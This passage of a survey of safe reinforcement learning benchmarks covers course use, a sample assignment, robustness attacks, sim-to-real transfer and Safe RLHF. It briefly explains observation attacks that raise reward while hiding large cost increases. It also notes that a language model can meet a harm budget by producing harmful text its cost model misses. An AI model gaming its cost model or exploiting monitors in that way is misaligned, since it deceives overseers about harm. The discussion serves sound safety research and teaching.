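The largest departure from Safety Gym came from control engineering. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, wanted a benchmark on which both reinforcement learning researchers and control engineers could test their methods. Its systems are simple: a cart that balances a pole, and a drone that moves either vertically or in a vertical plane. But the software gives the controller the equations of motion, which Safety Gym doesn't. For the vertical drone, the equation is

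acceleration = T/m − g,

where T is the thrust, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity.

Suppose the drone must stay below a ceiling and is rising at 2 metres per second. With its motors off, it will rise another 2² / (2 × 9.81) ≈ 0.20 metres before it starts to fall. A controller that uses this equation can cut the thrust in time, even if the drone has never touched the ceiling. Shah had argued that an agent can't avoid all violations if violations are its only way to discover the constraints, and a model of the system is one way to avoid this problem. This works only as far as the model is accurate, so Yuan and colleagues let users make it inaccurate by varying the drone's mass, adding noise to its sensors or motors, or pushing it with simulated wind.

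Constraints in safe-control-gym apply at every time step, with no budget for violations, and can limit motor commands as well as position. The suite also includes standard controllers from engineering, so students can check whether reinforcement learning does better than a method that uses the system's equations of motion.

The offline suites remove exploration. DSRL is a collection of recorded experience with rewards and costs, and OSRL is a library of algorithms that learn from it. The 2023 paper on datasets for offline safe reinforcement learning introduced both. The agent still has to meet a cost budget when tested, but it causes no harm in training because it doesn't act. Collecting the data may have caused harm, which the agent's score doesn't include.

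The tutorial *Labels, Costs, and Infos* in MASA's documentation (online in 2026) splits the cost function into one function that turns an observation into labels describing what happened and another that assigns costs to those labels. Readers step through a small grid world by hand and inspect each result without training anything. The tutorial would suit a lesson on specifying safety, because students can debate which events should count as harm separately from how to detect them.

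| Suite | What it kept | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (2021) | Separate costs, with agents judged on a constraint | Uses the free Bullet simulator; leaves harm during training out of its experiments |
| safe-control-gym (2021) | Gym's interface; constraints separate from reward | Applies constraints at every step; adds equations, disturbances and engineering controllers |
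| DSRL and OSRL (2023) | Costs and a budget | Agents learn from recorded data |
| *GUARD* (2024) | Costs, limits and the cost rate | Offers eight kinds of constraint and more varied robots |
| HASARD (2025) | Costs and a budget | Agents see first-person images from a version of the video game Doom |
| SafeOR-Gym (2025) | Costs separate from reward | Replaces robots with problems from operations research |
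| CRAX (2026) | An episode cost limit of 25 | Runs on graphics processors for speed |
| MASA (online in 2026) | Costs separate from reward | Derives costs from labels |
| PowerZoo (online in 2026) | Separate costs; 25 in its example | Replaces robots with power grids |

Most of these suites changed the robot, the simulator or the setting but kept the cost-and-budget design. A student can therefore reuse the same PPO-Lagrangian program in almost any of them, but trying several may teach little about different approaches to safety unless one of them is safe-control-gym.

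### Which software is still maintained

The successors are ageing too.

| Software | Latest release or change on record | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Change in April 2023 | Archived |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Change in July 2023 | Archived; its README recommends Safety-Gymnasium |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Version 1.2.0, in 2023 | Not archived, but no newer release by June 2026 |
| OmniSafe | Version 0.5.0, in May 2024 | Not archived; a beta of 0.5.1 also exists |

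The date for Bullet-Safety-Gym comes from Ecosyste.ms, and the date for OmniSafe comes from Safety CLI, a service that checks packages for security problems. As of June 2026, OmniSafe had been downloaded about 1,200 times in the previous month, and version 0.5.0 made up 77% of downloads over the previous quarter. These figures include automated tests, so they don't measure how many people use OmniSafe.

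OmniSafe's developers tried to avoid the problems of the 2019 code by relying on few outside packages, but they list only Python 3.8 to 3.10 as tested, and 3.10 came out in 2021. They don't officially support Windows. Anyone setting an exercise should therefore specify the exact version of Python and of each package, and test the installation on a clean machine first. The developers' group, PKU-Alignment, now describes its work on its own page as aligning large language models, so the suites' users may have to write updates for newer versions of Python themselves.

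## How courses use the suites

Instructors who publish their course material mostly use Safety Gym and its successors in lectures and student research. Graded homework that uses these suites is much harder to find, and several courses on safe robots use other software.

### Lectures on constrained learning

Poupart's lecture at the University of Waterloo on 6 February 2025 follows the 2019 release closely. He listed the Safety Gym paper by Ray and colleagues as one of two complementary readings, took his only slide of results from it, and presented two algorithms based on PPO. The slides contain no exercise, so students see published curves of return and cost but don't measure either themselves.

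Poupart's table classifies constraints by whether they apply to each step or to a whole episode, and by whether they must hold always, with high probability or on average. Safety Gym's budget is one of these six combinations, a limit on whole episodes that must hold on average. All the algorithms in the lecture are for constraints on averages.

One of them, PPO-Penalty, was not among the five in the Safety Gym comparison. It has no adjustable multiplier. After the ordinary PPO update, the program takes each episode in the batch whose cost was over the budget and makes its actions less probable, in proportion to the cost that followed each one.

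Suppose the budget is 25 and a robot's episodes alternate between costs of 0 and 40. The average is 20, so the policy satisfies the constraint, but PPO-Penalty still penalizes every episode with a cost of 40. This happens because Poupart's derivation starts from a penalty on the average cost and then approximates the average with the cost of a single episode. Students who implement the pseudocode therefore push the agent towards a stricter requirement than the original constraint.

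Ding Zhao's 2022 course at Carnegie Mellon covered both constrained learning and control theory. Its schedule, Safe AI Lab's *Trustworthy AI, Spring 2022* (2022), lists 27 lectures. Two share a title that lists CMDPs and Lagrangian methods, with TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian as examples. The next lecture is about reachability and barrier functions, which engineers use to keep a system out of unsafe states altogether. The schedule doesn't specify any software or safety metric.

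For a 2026 course at Seoul National University, Oh, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, starts with the weakness of averages. He shows two distributions of total cost that have the same average, although one of them leads to failure more often. His solution is to limit CVaR, the average cost in the worst episodes. He estimates it from the average and the standard deviation by assuming that costs follow a normal distribution. For the worst tenth of episodes, the estimate is

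CVaR ≈ average + 1.755 × standard deviation.

We can try this on the erratic agent from the section on budgets, which has a cost of 0 in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth. Its average cost is 25 and the standard deviation is 75, so the estimate is about 157, while the true value is 250. For the steady agent, which has a cost of 25 in every episode, the estimate is exactly 25. The approximation ranks the two agents correctly but understates the danger of the erratic one, because that agent's costs are far from normally distributed.

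Oh's experiments include Safety Gym's Point-Goal task, and one of his measures is the total number of constraint violations during training. Students in this course therefore see harm during learning reported as a separate result. His other measure, reward divided by the number of violations, is harder to defend because an agent can make up for violations by earning more reward. For example, a return of 2 with 2 violations and a return of 60 with 60 violations both score 1.

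### Rebuilding published algorithms

Guo (2023), in *Balancing Performance and Safety in RL*, describes a course in which students re-implemented research papers and wrote blog posts about them. At least four of the fourteen papers present methods for constrained problems, including CPO, the PID Lagrangian method and Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), which subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and learns λ. Other students worked on adversarial attacks, reversibility, barrier certificates or learning from recorded data. The course covered a much wider range of ideas about safety than a course built on one suite would, although each group implemented only one of them.

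ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* is a tutorial on RCPO that doesn't use Safety Gym. It adds the method to an existing PPO program and limits the average torque in the motors of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Ordinary Gym environments don't return a cost, so the tutorial first modifies them to do so. With a learned λ, the robot walked and stayed within the torque limit. With λ fixed at 10 or 100, it applied no torque and stood still, which clearly demonstrates Ray and colleagues' point about severe penalties.

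The tutorial's code contains a possible mistake that students could learn from. According to a comment, the program updates λ by adding a multiple of C − α, where C is the measured cost and α is the limit. But the line below it subtracts a variable called `constraint_lambda` instead of α, and elsewhere in the tutorial that name refers to the multiplier. If it does here too, the update does not depend on the limit, and λ moves towards C. The variable may just be badly named, since the reported robot did stay within the limit. A student could check by changing the limit and seeing whether the robot's torque changes with it.

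### A student project with OmniSafe

In a much larger project in 2023–24, six Carleton College students (Bradie, Haas and colleagues, *Safety First*) tested how the settings of constrained algorithms affect their performance. They used OmniSafe to compare eight algorithms: PPO, TRPO and three constrained versions of each. One version used a Lagrange multiplier, another used Simmer, which changes the budget during training, and the third, which the students programmed themselves, combined the two.

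The students worked on two tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, CarGoal2 and the humanoid task with a speed limit. They started with OmniSafe's default settings, a cost limit of 25 and 10,000 batches of 1,024 steps.

On the humanoid task, PPO had a return of nearly 7,000 and an average cost of about 800. With a cost limit of 100, its constrained versions still reached returns of about 6,000, at a far lower cost. TRPO's cost never exceeded even the limit of 25, so nothing pushed up the multiplier in TRPO-Lagrangian, which behaved almost exactly like TRPO.

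The car was much harder to train. PPO had a return of about 25 and TRPO about 18, both with costs of around 200. With a cost limit of 25, the constrained versions had low or negative returns and still exceeded the limit. A negative return means the robot was mostly moving away from its goals. The students concluded that the limit was too low for the robot to learn, and tried limits of 50, 100 and 150.

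Higher limits generally produced higher returns, but there were exceptions. PPO with Simmer had positive returns at limits of 25, 50 and 150 but a negative one at 100. TRPO-Lagrangian met a limit of 100 in one experiment but did not reliably meet it in another. The students ran most of their early experiments with a single random seed to save time, so these exceptions may well be due to chance.

Two other changes helped more. Making λ adjust ten or a hundred times more slowly raised PPO-Lagrangian's return while its cost still ended within the limit of 100. The second change was using batches of 20,000 steps while keeping total training almost the same. These are the approximate returns for the car at that limit.

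| Algorithm | 1,024 steps per batch | 20,000 steps per batch |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Under 5 | 10 |
| PPO with Simmer | Not reliably above 0 | Above 5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Under 5 | 10 to 25 |
| TRPO with Simmer | Below 0 | Nearly 15 |

Bradie and colleagues called the larger batches by far their most effective change. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the large batches contained twenty episodes each and the small ones about one. With the small batches, the algorithm therefore adjusted both the policy and λ based on a single attempt.

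But if λ is updated once per batch, as is usual, the larger batches also slowed λ down by cutting the number of updates from 10,000 to 500. The students had already found that slowing λ helped on its own. Larger batches also improved TRPO on the humanoid task, which had no multiplier, so the slower λ can't be the whole explanation. The students could have separated the two effects by raising the learning rate of λ in proportion to the batch size.

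The project deals less well with harm during training. Bradie and colleagues introduced safe exploration with the example of a self-driving car that must not learn its way around a neighbourhood by driving recklessly. Yet they explained that a slower λ works because the agent can at first ignore the cost limit and learn to earn rewards. At the unconstrained cost of about 200 per episode, every 1,000 episodes add about 200,000 unsafe steps. The students plotted cost throughout training but judged their settings by later returns and whether the cost came down to the limit. A table of cost rates would have shown how much harm occurred while training the better final policies.

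Their discussion of what safety means is more thoughtful. They distinguished harms that must practically never happen, such as breaking a Mars rover or hitting a pedestrian, from those that a designer can limit on average. They argued that losing a few of a warehouse's eighty cleaning robots might be acceptable, and concluded that developers "will need to establish and justify their acceptable costs". The Safety Gym paper gives less justification for its limit of 25.

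The students raised their limit to 100 because 25 produced too little reward. In episodes of 1,000 steps, a limit of 100 lets the robot be unsafe a tenth of the time. They recognised that adjusting the limit raised ethical dilemmas, and preferred larger batches partly to avoid these. With more time, they would have liked to give the agent ethical rules for choosing the least bad option when all are unsafe.

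### Courses that start from hard constraints

Other instructors teach students to rule out unsafe behaviour instead of budgeting for it. Toussaint and Hönig (2024) illustrate the difference in *Robot Learning Weekly Exercise 8*, set at TU Berlin, with a robot that can choose between two actions. Action *a* has a 90% chance of taking it to the goal and a 10% chance of taking it into a trap. Action *b* has a 20% chance of taking it to the goal and otherwise leaves it where it is.

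The model answer is to repeat *b*, which takes five steps on average but never leads to the trap. In a constrained Markov decision process with a cost of 1 for the trap, this would be the answer only if the budget were zero. A budget of 0.1 would allow *a*, and a budget of 0.05 would allow the robot to try *a* half the time and otherwise repeat *b*.

In the same exercise, students sort safe-control-gym's algorithms into groups, find the equations of motion in the code, and limit a simulated drone's horizontal position to between −1 and 2. They then plot the flight and compare it with a flight under the default settings. The drone counts as safe if it stays within the bounds. The model answer lists PPO under "not related to safety" and includes neither CPO nor any Lagrangian method. When asked how to specify what safety means, students can answer correctly by pointing to the configuration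 file, without explaining why the bounds should be −1 and 2.

Specialists in formal verification teach a method called *shielding*. A shield is a program that blocks any action by the agent that could lead to a violation. In TU Graz's *Model Checking SS25 Assignment 11* (2025), students generate shields with the tool tempest and test how they affect reinforcement learning in MiniGridSafe. The instructors supply all the software as a Docker image, a ready-made package that runs the same way on any computer, which avoids the installation problems of the older suites.

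Utrecht University's *Lecture 4* explains that a shield requires a safety rule written in formal logic and a simplified model of the environment. Students have to state exactly what must never happen, but they don't have to choose a budget. They also need to know enough about the environment to model it, while a Safety Gym agent doesn't need that knowledge.

Changliu Liu's course on provably safe robots at Carnegie Mellon, described in CMU's *16-883 Special Topics* (2025), covered constrained learning late in the term, with one lecture on the GUARD suite on 1 April. Students did their homework with SPARK, a toolbox for humanoid safety. Three assignments counted for 45 of the 100 marks, a project for another 45 and participation for 10. Liu set the last assignment on 21 March, before the GUARD lecture, and collected it on 4 April, so students probably had no homework on GUARD.

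The 2026 course *Embodied Artificial Intelligence Safety* at the same university also begins with control theory, including filters that correct unsafe actions, and later covers safety requirements expressed in language.

Stanford University's *MS&E 318* (2026) is a PhD seminar on enforcing hard constraints in machine learning. Its topics include safe reinforcement learning, classical optimisation and language models, and a research project makes up most of the grade. According to Stanford University's *Learning Goals* (2026), students should be able to compare Lagrangian methods with projecting a model's output onto the set of permitted answers and with building an optimisation solver into the model. They should also learn to evaluate safety claims in published papers critically. A class could begin with Safety-Gymnasium's mistaken claim about the speed-limit tasks.

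At KTH in Stockholm, Linard (2022) taught students to distinguish between objective, normative and perceived safety. If a robot rushes past someone ten centimetres away, a cost for contact would be zero, but the person may feel unsafe. Later in the course, students learn to build shields from human feedback, which can take such reactions into account.

Master's students at the University of Twente can choose an assignment, *Safe Robot Learning*, on constrained reinforcement learning with energy limits. A faster or heavier robot has more energy and can hit harder, so an energy limit, unlike Safety Gym's indicator cost, reflects how bad a collision could be.

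### Collisions avoided by standing still

*Interactive Learning on Safe Navigation in Cluster Dynamic Environments* (Chen, Chen and Yang, 2022), a course project at Georgia Tech, shows the value of measuring more than collisions. It omits Lagrangian methods and CPO because they offer no safety guarantee. Instead, it compares ordinary reinforcement learning with two safeguards, a controller that replaces unsafe actions with the nearest safe ones and a person who supplies a safe action while the simulation is paused.

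In the students' main environment, the robot had to cross an area with fifty moving obstacles. They trained each method three times for 200 episodes and tested it thirty times in all.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Stayed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 17% | 50% | 33% |
| Human intervention | 10% | 27% | 63% |
| Safety controller | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Human intervention nearly halved the robot's collision rate, but mainly because most robots trained with it never left the start. Among the robots that did leave, 73% of those trained with human intervention collided, compared with 75% of those trained without any safeguard, so human intervention had hardly taught them to avoid obstacles. Chen and colleagues noticed the high halting rate and concluded that human intervention had failed to produce safe navigation. They suspected this was partly because people could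 see the whole area while the robot could observe only three obstacles.

The safety controller's perfect score depends on information that a Safety Gym agent doesn't have. The students acknowledged that the controller needs a model of how the robot moves and accurate sensor data.

### General courses on AI safety

General courses on AI safety do not feature constrained reinforcement learning prominently. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety designed an eight-week course for students with a background in deep learning. *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)* (2023) lists the course's subjects as robustness, alignment, monitoring, systemic safety and the foundations of existential risk. The outline of a machine learning safety course indexed by Ecosyste.ms starts with safety engineering. Ray and colleagues took their argument for constraints from that field, so a course can teach the reasoning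 behind Safety Gym without teaching its algorithms.

ARENA, a programme that trains people for technical work in AI safety, teaches PPO. *PPO and RLHF*, part of the unofficial study guide ARENA in 12 weeks, describes a week in which students use PPO to balance a pole on a cart and then apply the same method to text from a language model. The guide's main subjects are interpretability, reinforcement learning, evaluations of language models and alignment science. Constrained learning is not among them, although individual exercises might touch on it.

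In 2026, Imperial College London presented constrained reinforcement learning to the public at a festival, as a game with characters such as a "speed chaser" and a "safety cruiser". The poster describes the characters by how heavily they penalise mistakes and doesn't give them a cost limit. Visitors therefore seem to learn about fixed penalties, the approach that Ray and colleagues wanted constraints to replace.

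### Did the software decide what students learn?

In the Carleton project, OmniSafe supplied the students with tasks, a cost signal, working algorithms, a cost limit of 25 and a learning rate for λ. The students questioned these settings only when the results were poor. Without such software, six students would have struggled to compare eight algorithms. Even the short RCPO tutorial had to modify its environment first. A ready-made suite also makes marking easier, since an instructor can see whether a cost curve ends below the limit. The two Lagrangian algorithms in the title of Zhao's lectures are the ones OpenAI released in 2019.

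Much of the theory predates Safety Gym, including Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs, the 2017 CPO paper, and RCPO. Ray and colleagues drew on a wide range of earlier work and already called the CMDP the de facto standard for describing constraints in constrained reinforcement learning. Poupart could have taught most of his lecture without the suite, and many robotics instructors had free access to it but chose something else.

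An instructor's own research may matter more than either. Most of Oh's lecture presents papers he wrote with his group. Zhao co-wrote a paper on constrained reinforcement learning in 2020, two years before his course. Liu had helped develop the safety controller in the Georgia Tech project, and her course is about control methods of that kind. These instructors would probably have taught much the same ideas with different software.

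The suites seem to have had little influence on whether a course teaches constraints, but more on the details students work with when it does, such as the task, the cost function and the budget. The evidence is thin because it depends heavily on one project. Public syllabi are also only a sample, since many universities keep course material behind a login, and a search for safe reinforcement learning is more likely to find courses that teach it.

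No published study appears to have measured what students learn about safety from these suites. A small experiment could provide some evidence. Half of a class would receive a ready-made cost function, and the other half would write its own. Both halves would then list the possible harms in an environment they had not seen.

### A sample assignment

An instructor could combine some of these approaches in one assignment. The example below uses SafetyPointGoal1 and the PPO-Lagrangian program from Safe Policy Optimization, with the λ update removed. It suits groups of six.

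In the scenario, a delivery robot makes 200 trips a day through a warehouse. The hazards are strips of floor where staff sometimes walk. One episode represents one trip, and each of its 1,000 steps represents a tenth of a second.

1. Drive the robot by hand in the `Debug` version. Find a harm that has no cost and explain which setting is responsible.
2. Before any training, choose a cost budget and defend it in 400 words.
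3. Write the λ update and test it with budgets of 0 and 1,000.
4. Agree on one budget as a group. Each student then trains one agent with that budget and one with a budget of 25, using a different random seed from the rest of the group. A group that has settled on 25 compares it with 10.
5. For each budget, report the final return, the final episode cost, the share of test episodes over budget and the total number of unsafe steps in training. Plot every run separately.
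6. Decide whether to keep the budget, and explain why.

If each agent trains for 10 million steps, each student needs about 13 core-hours at the speed of Spoor and colleagues' experiments, or less than two hours on an eight-core computer. The group gets six runs for each budget.

The second task needs precise instructions, or students will simply write that 25 is standard. The question could be:

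*How many seconds per day does your budget allow the robot to spend in the strips? Who bears the risk, and why should they accept it? Is a limit on the average enough? Would your answer change if the robot trained in the real warehouse? You may not use the robot's return as a reason.*

A good answer might start by converting the benchmark's budget of 25 steps into time, which gives 2.5 seconds per trip, or 500 seconds per day. If a survey of the warehouse showed that somebody is in a given strip 2% of the time, the robot would share a strip with a person for about 10 seconds a day. If staff and their safety officer accept no more than 2 seconds, the budget has to be 5 steps.

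The student should also state the assumptions behind this number. One is that the robot's visits are unrelated to people's movements, which would be wrong if both are busiest at the same time of day. An average of 5 also allows the robot to spend 25 seconds in the strips on one trip in fifty, so the student might add a limit on the longest stay. Training in the warehouse would take 10,000 trips. Even if the robot met its budget from the first trip, it would spend 5,000 seconds in the strips, about 100 of them with somebody there. An untrained robot would almost certainly do worse, which is a good reason to train it in simulation or with the strips closed.

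| Part | Marks | Requirements for full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Uncounted harm | 15 | Identifies a real gap in the cost function and traces it to a setting |
| Choice of budget | 25 | Converts the budget into seconds, identifies who is at risk, states assumptions and considers both bad trips and training |
| Code | 20 | λ stays at zero with a budget of 1,000 and never falls with a budget of 0 |
| Results | 25 | Reports all four measures and every run, including failures |
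| Final decision | 15 | Uses the results to defend or change the budget |

A student whose robot exceeds its budget can still get full marks by reporting this clearly. In the final task, students may use the return as a reason to raise the budget, but they must state how many more seconds per day the robot would spend near people and explain why the extra deliveries are worth that time.

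## Cost budgets on robots and in language models

In the sample assignment, the delivery robot trains and works in the same simulated warehouse. In a real warehouse, the walkways might move or the robot might be given a different job, and Ray and colleagues recommended using Safety Gym to study both kinds of change. Their first transfer problem is how quickly an agent adapts when only the safety requirements change. The second is that an agent may forget its safe behaviour while learning a new task under the same requirements.

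UCP, a method from 2026, partly addresses the first problem by letting a user change the budget without retraining. But a new budget doesn't help if the rules change what has a cost, as when vases start to have one at level 2.

The second problem can arise even if the network forgets nothing, because λ is scaled to the old task's reward. If the rewards in the two-route example double, for instance, a λ of 0.15 is too low to keep the agent on the slow route. With the step size used earlier, λ takes four batches to rise above 0.24, where the slow route becomes the better choice again. Starting the new task with a higher λ would be a simple precaution.

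Other experiments keep the task and the rules but change what the robot senses or how the physical world responds.

### Disturbed observations

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tests policies that have almost no cost in simulation by disturbing their observations. The policies were trained with the PID version of PPO-Lagrangian on two tasks. In Run, a robot earns reward for speed but has to stay between two boundaries and under a speed limit. In Circle, it earns reward for circling but has to stay within a region smaller than the circle.

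The disturbance could change each reading by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the four-legged Ant. The simulator still used the true state to calculate rewards and costs. One attack used false readings that would lead the policy to the actions with the highest expected cost, and another used those that would lead to the highest expected reward. The table shows the reward and then the cost under the second attack. The last two columns are for policies trained under the first attack.

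| Task | Ordinary policy, undisturbed | Ordinary policy, attacked | Attack-trained policy, undisturbed | Attack-trained policy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 0.2 | 625 / 184.1 | 506 / 0.0 | 549 / 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 0.0 | 359 / 78.8 | 263 / 0.0 | 282 / 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 1.3 | 714 / 120.7 | 615 / 0.0 | 676 / 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 296 / 89.2 | 270 / 0.0 | 248 / 9.0 |
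| Drone-Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 122 / 20.0 | 310 / 0.0 | 251 / 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 232 / 80.6 | 122 / 1.2 | 108 / 9.0 |

On Car-Run, an attack that used false readings to raise the reward increased it by 11% and took the cost from almost nothing to 184. An operator who watched only the return would have thought the robot was doing better. Liu and colleagues explain why the attack works. Any policy that earns more than the best feasible policy must be over budget, since otherwise it would be the best feasible policy. False readings that raise the reward above that level therefore also push the policy over its limit.

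Training under attack made the policies much safer, even against an attack they had not trained on, but they earned 10% to 56% less reward when they were not under attack.

These are worst cases, because the attacks used estimates of the policy's future reward and cost to choose each false reading, which a dirty sensor can't do. A less well-aimed attack raised the ordinary Car-Run policy's cost only to 3.7. But a car trained with random noise did no better against the strong attack than one trained without it, so adding noise to a simulator is not a reliable defence.

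### From the simulator to a physical robot

Ray and colleagues expected developers to start training in the real world. Tangri and Calliess (2026) write in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* that this is still rare for high-stakes systems. The danger from a policy trained in simulation comes when it first runs on a real machine.

The usual preparation is *domain randomisation*, training in many simulators with different physical settings, such as friction. With a cost budget, the policy has to meet the limit on average across the simulators. A policy with a cost of 10 on half of the simulated floors and 40 on the other half meets a budget of 25, but if the real floor is like the second half, its cost will be 40.

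As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, make the robot avoid situations in which the simulators disagree. At each step, several simulators with different settings predict what will happen next, and the training cost becomes

c + κ × (variance of the predicted next states),

where κ sets the degree of pessimism. If the simulators disagree about whether a car will skid in a fast turn, for example, the turn has a higher cost.

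The real cost provably stays within the budget if the added amount is large enough to cover the simulators' true error. Nobody knows that error in advance, so the method uses the simulators' disagreement in its place. This is reasonable when the real world resembles at least some of the simulators. If they all leave out the same thing, their predictions will agree but be wrong.

On two physical robots, a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1, SPiDR stayed within the budget, while policies from plain domain randomisation greatly exceeded it despite meeting it in simulation. SPiDR also performed the task better on the car, because the other policies drove too fast and overshot the target. With a rival method designed for uncertain physics, the Go1 followed its commands in about 12% of trials and fell in the rest. It never fell with SPiDR. SPiDR also met the budget on the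 Go1 when combined with PPO and a learned multiplier, a setup close to what students write.

Each policy had only five trials on the car and ten on the Go1. A policy that falls one time in ten has about a one in three chance of getting through ten trials without falling.

Tangri and Calliess object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to the particular policy about to run on a particular machine. Their method, Dejavu, tests each new policy before it acts, using records from an older policy that already operates safely. If the old policy took a risky shortcut 10% of the time and the new one would take it 20% of the time, Dejavu counts the recorded costs that followed the shortcut double. It then calculates an upper confidence bound on the new policy's cost and deploys the policy only if that bound is within the limit.

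Dejavu also limits the chance that it ever deploys an unsafe policy. The simplest version divides a total allowance of 5% among successive tests, with 2.5% for the first, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third, and the sum never exceeds 5% however many tests follow. A poor simulator doesn't weaken the guarantee, but it means the test needs more real data.

The new policy has to behave much like the old one, because the weights multiply over an episode. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely to take each recorded action, the weight after 100 steps is about 13,800. Dejavu certifies only the average cost, which can be low even if a few episodes have very high costs.

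Engineers working on legged robots also constrain quantities other than harm. *ECO* (2026) limits the energy a humanoid uses for walking, and describes an earlier method that turned most reward terms into constraints to avoid tuning their weights. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) cites a comparison by Lee and colleagues in which separating constraints from rewards simplified the training of four-legged robots and improved their transfer from simulation. The paper still calls constrained methods on humanoid hardware an open challenge. A student who has learned to set up a CMDP can apply that skill here, where the cost may be battery power.

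### Safe RLHF

Some of the researchers who built Safety-Gymnasium also applied a cost budget to language models. Developers commonly train these models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that score well. Each comparison has to cover everything people care about, which makes it hard to choose when the more helpful response is also the more harmful one.

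In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to commit a murder, a detailed plan ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. The crowdworkers also labelled each response, marking it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a *cost model*, C, which gives a positive number to responses it classifies as harmful and a negative number to the rest. This applies the 2019 suggestion that developers could learn costs from human data.

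Dai and colleagues wanted C ≤ 0 for every response, but this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. They limited the average instead:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ b.

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's response and b is the budget, which the paper writes as −d. The Lagrange multiplier λ rises and falls much as it does in PPO-Lagrangian.

| | Safety Gym | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
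| Hazard | A marked circle, for example | Content in any of 14 categories of harm |
| Cost | 0 or 1, from the simulator's own records | A positive or negative number, predicted by a model |
| Episode | 1,000 steps | One response |
| Budget | An average of 25 unsafe steps | An average predicted cost of b |
| Situations | Random layouts from a fixed distribution | Prompts that researchers changed between rounds |

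A student would recognise the two objectives and the learned λ in Safe RLHF, but the budget means something different. A budget of zero in Safety Gym rules out practically every unsafe step, but in Safe RLHF, very harmless responses can offset harmful ones. If nine responses each have a cost of −2 and the tenth has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, which satisfies a budget of zero.

The cost also has no natural unit. The student with the delivery robot could convert the budget into seconds near people, but nobody can say whether users should accept an average predicted cost of −0.8. A developer can measure the share of harmful responses afterwards and adjust b to change it, but this brings back some of the trial and error that budgets were supposed to remove.

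### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful responses to 53.08% of their test prompts. Three rounds of training reduced this to 2.45%. In comparisons by human judges, the model's Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which means that judges would prefer the final model to the original about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

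From the second round on, researchers also looked for prompts that made the model misbehave and added them to the training data. Dai and colleagues say this made the model more harmless too, so the constraint doesn't account for all of the improvement. A better test of the learned λ is their comparison of it with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. The lowest and highest penalties improved one objective but worsened the other, and even the middle ones, 1 and 2, did worse than Safe RLHF. GPT-4, another language model, judged that comparison.

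Separate questions also made the crowdworkers more consistent. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. This modestly supports the 2019 conjecture that safety requirements are easier to learn when they have their own function.

A cost model trained on data from all three rounds gave the wrong label, safe or harmful, to about 14% of responses, whereas Safety Gym's cost function always detects when the robot's centre is inside a hazard. People labelled the responses behind the 2.45% figure, so it doesn't depend on the cost model. During training, however, λ changes with the predicted harm, so a language model can satisfy its budget by writing harmful text that the cost model fails to recognise.

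Reading the harmful responses during training was also hard on the crowdworkers. Dai and colleagues offered them regular meet-ups to reduce stress, but the budget did not include this harm.

### Later work on language models

Much of the later research looks for guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence for two algorithms that do not fit a reward model first. It also treats the user's exchanges with the model as a continuing sequence, whereas Safe RLHF handles only single responses.

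Neither change makes the model safe while it is learning. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses that problem, which Safety Gym started with. Some training methods make small changes to a model, collect human feedback on the altered versions and use it to update the original. An altered version may exceed a harmlessness limit even if the original doesn't. The paper therefore requires every version that runs during training to stay within all the limits, and proves that its algorithm achieves this with high probability. This matters most if the feedback comes from ordinary users instead of paid labellers who expect to see harmful text.

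### Robots that take instructions

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces a robot's movements. Training one under a cost budget combines the difficulties of physical robots with those of learned costs. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, notes that feedback from physical trials is expensive and that unsafe exploration by a robot has different kinds of consequences than generating text.

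SafeVLA, an early method, builds constraints into reinforcement learning. *VLSA* (2025) argues that such training treats safety as a soft objective and has no mechanism to enforce a boundary at runtime. It proposes adding a separate layer that needs no training and enforces explicit constraints then.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) changes the training instead. It argues that Lagrangian limits on expected cost often leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. Its alternative, from the same tradition as the worst-moment score of Fisac and colleagues, uses a network to estimate from camera images whether the robot is still in a region where it can operate safely. Training maximises reward inside that region and teaches the robot to recover near the region's edge. The paper reports a 57% lower cumulative cost on average and a task success rate 0.13 higher than SafeVLA's across five benchmarks.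 Another AI model provides the supervision by scoring images against a written rubric, so nobody has to label costs by hand, but the scoring model's mistakes become part of the training.

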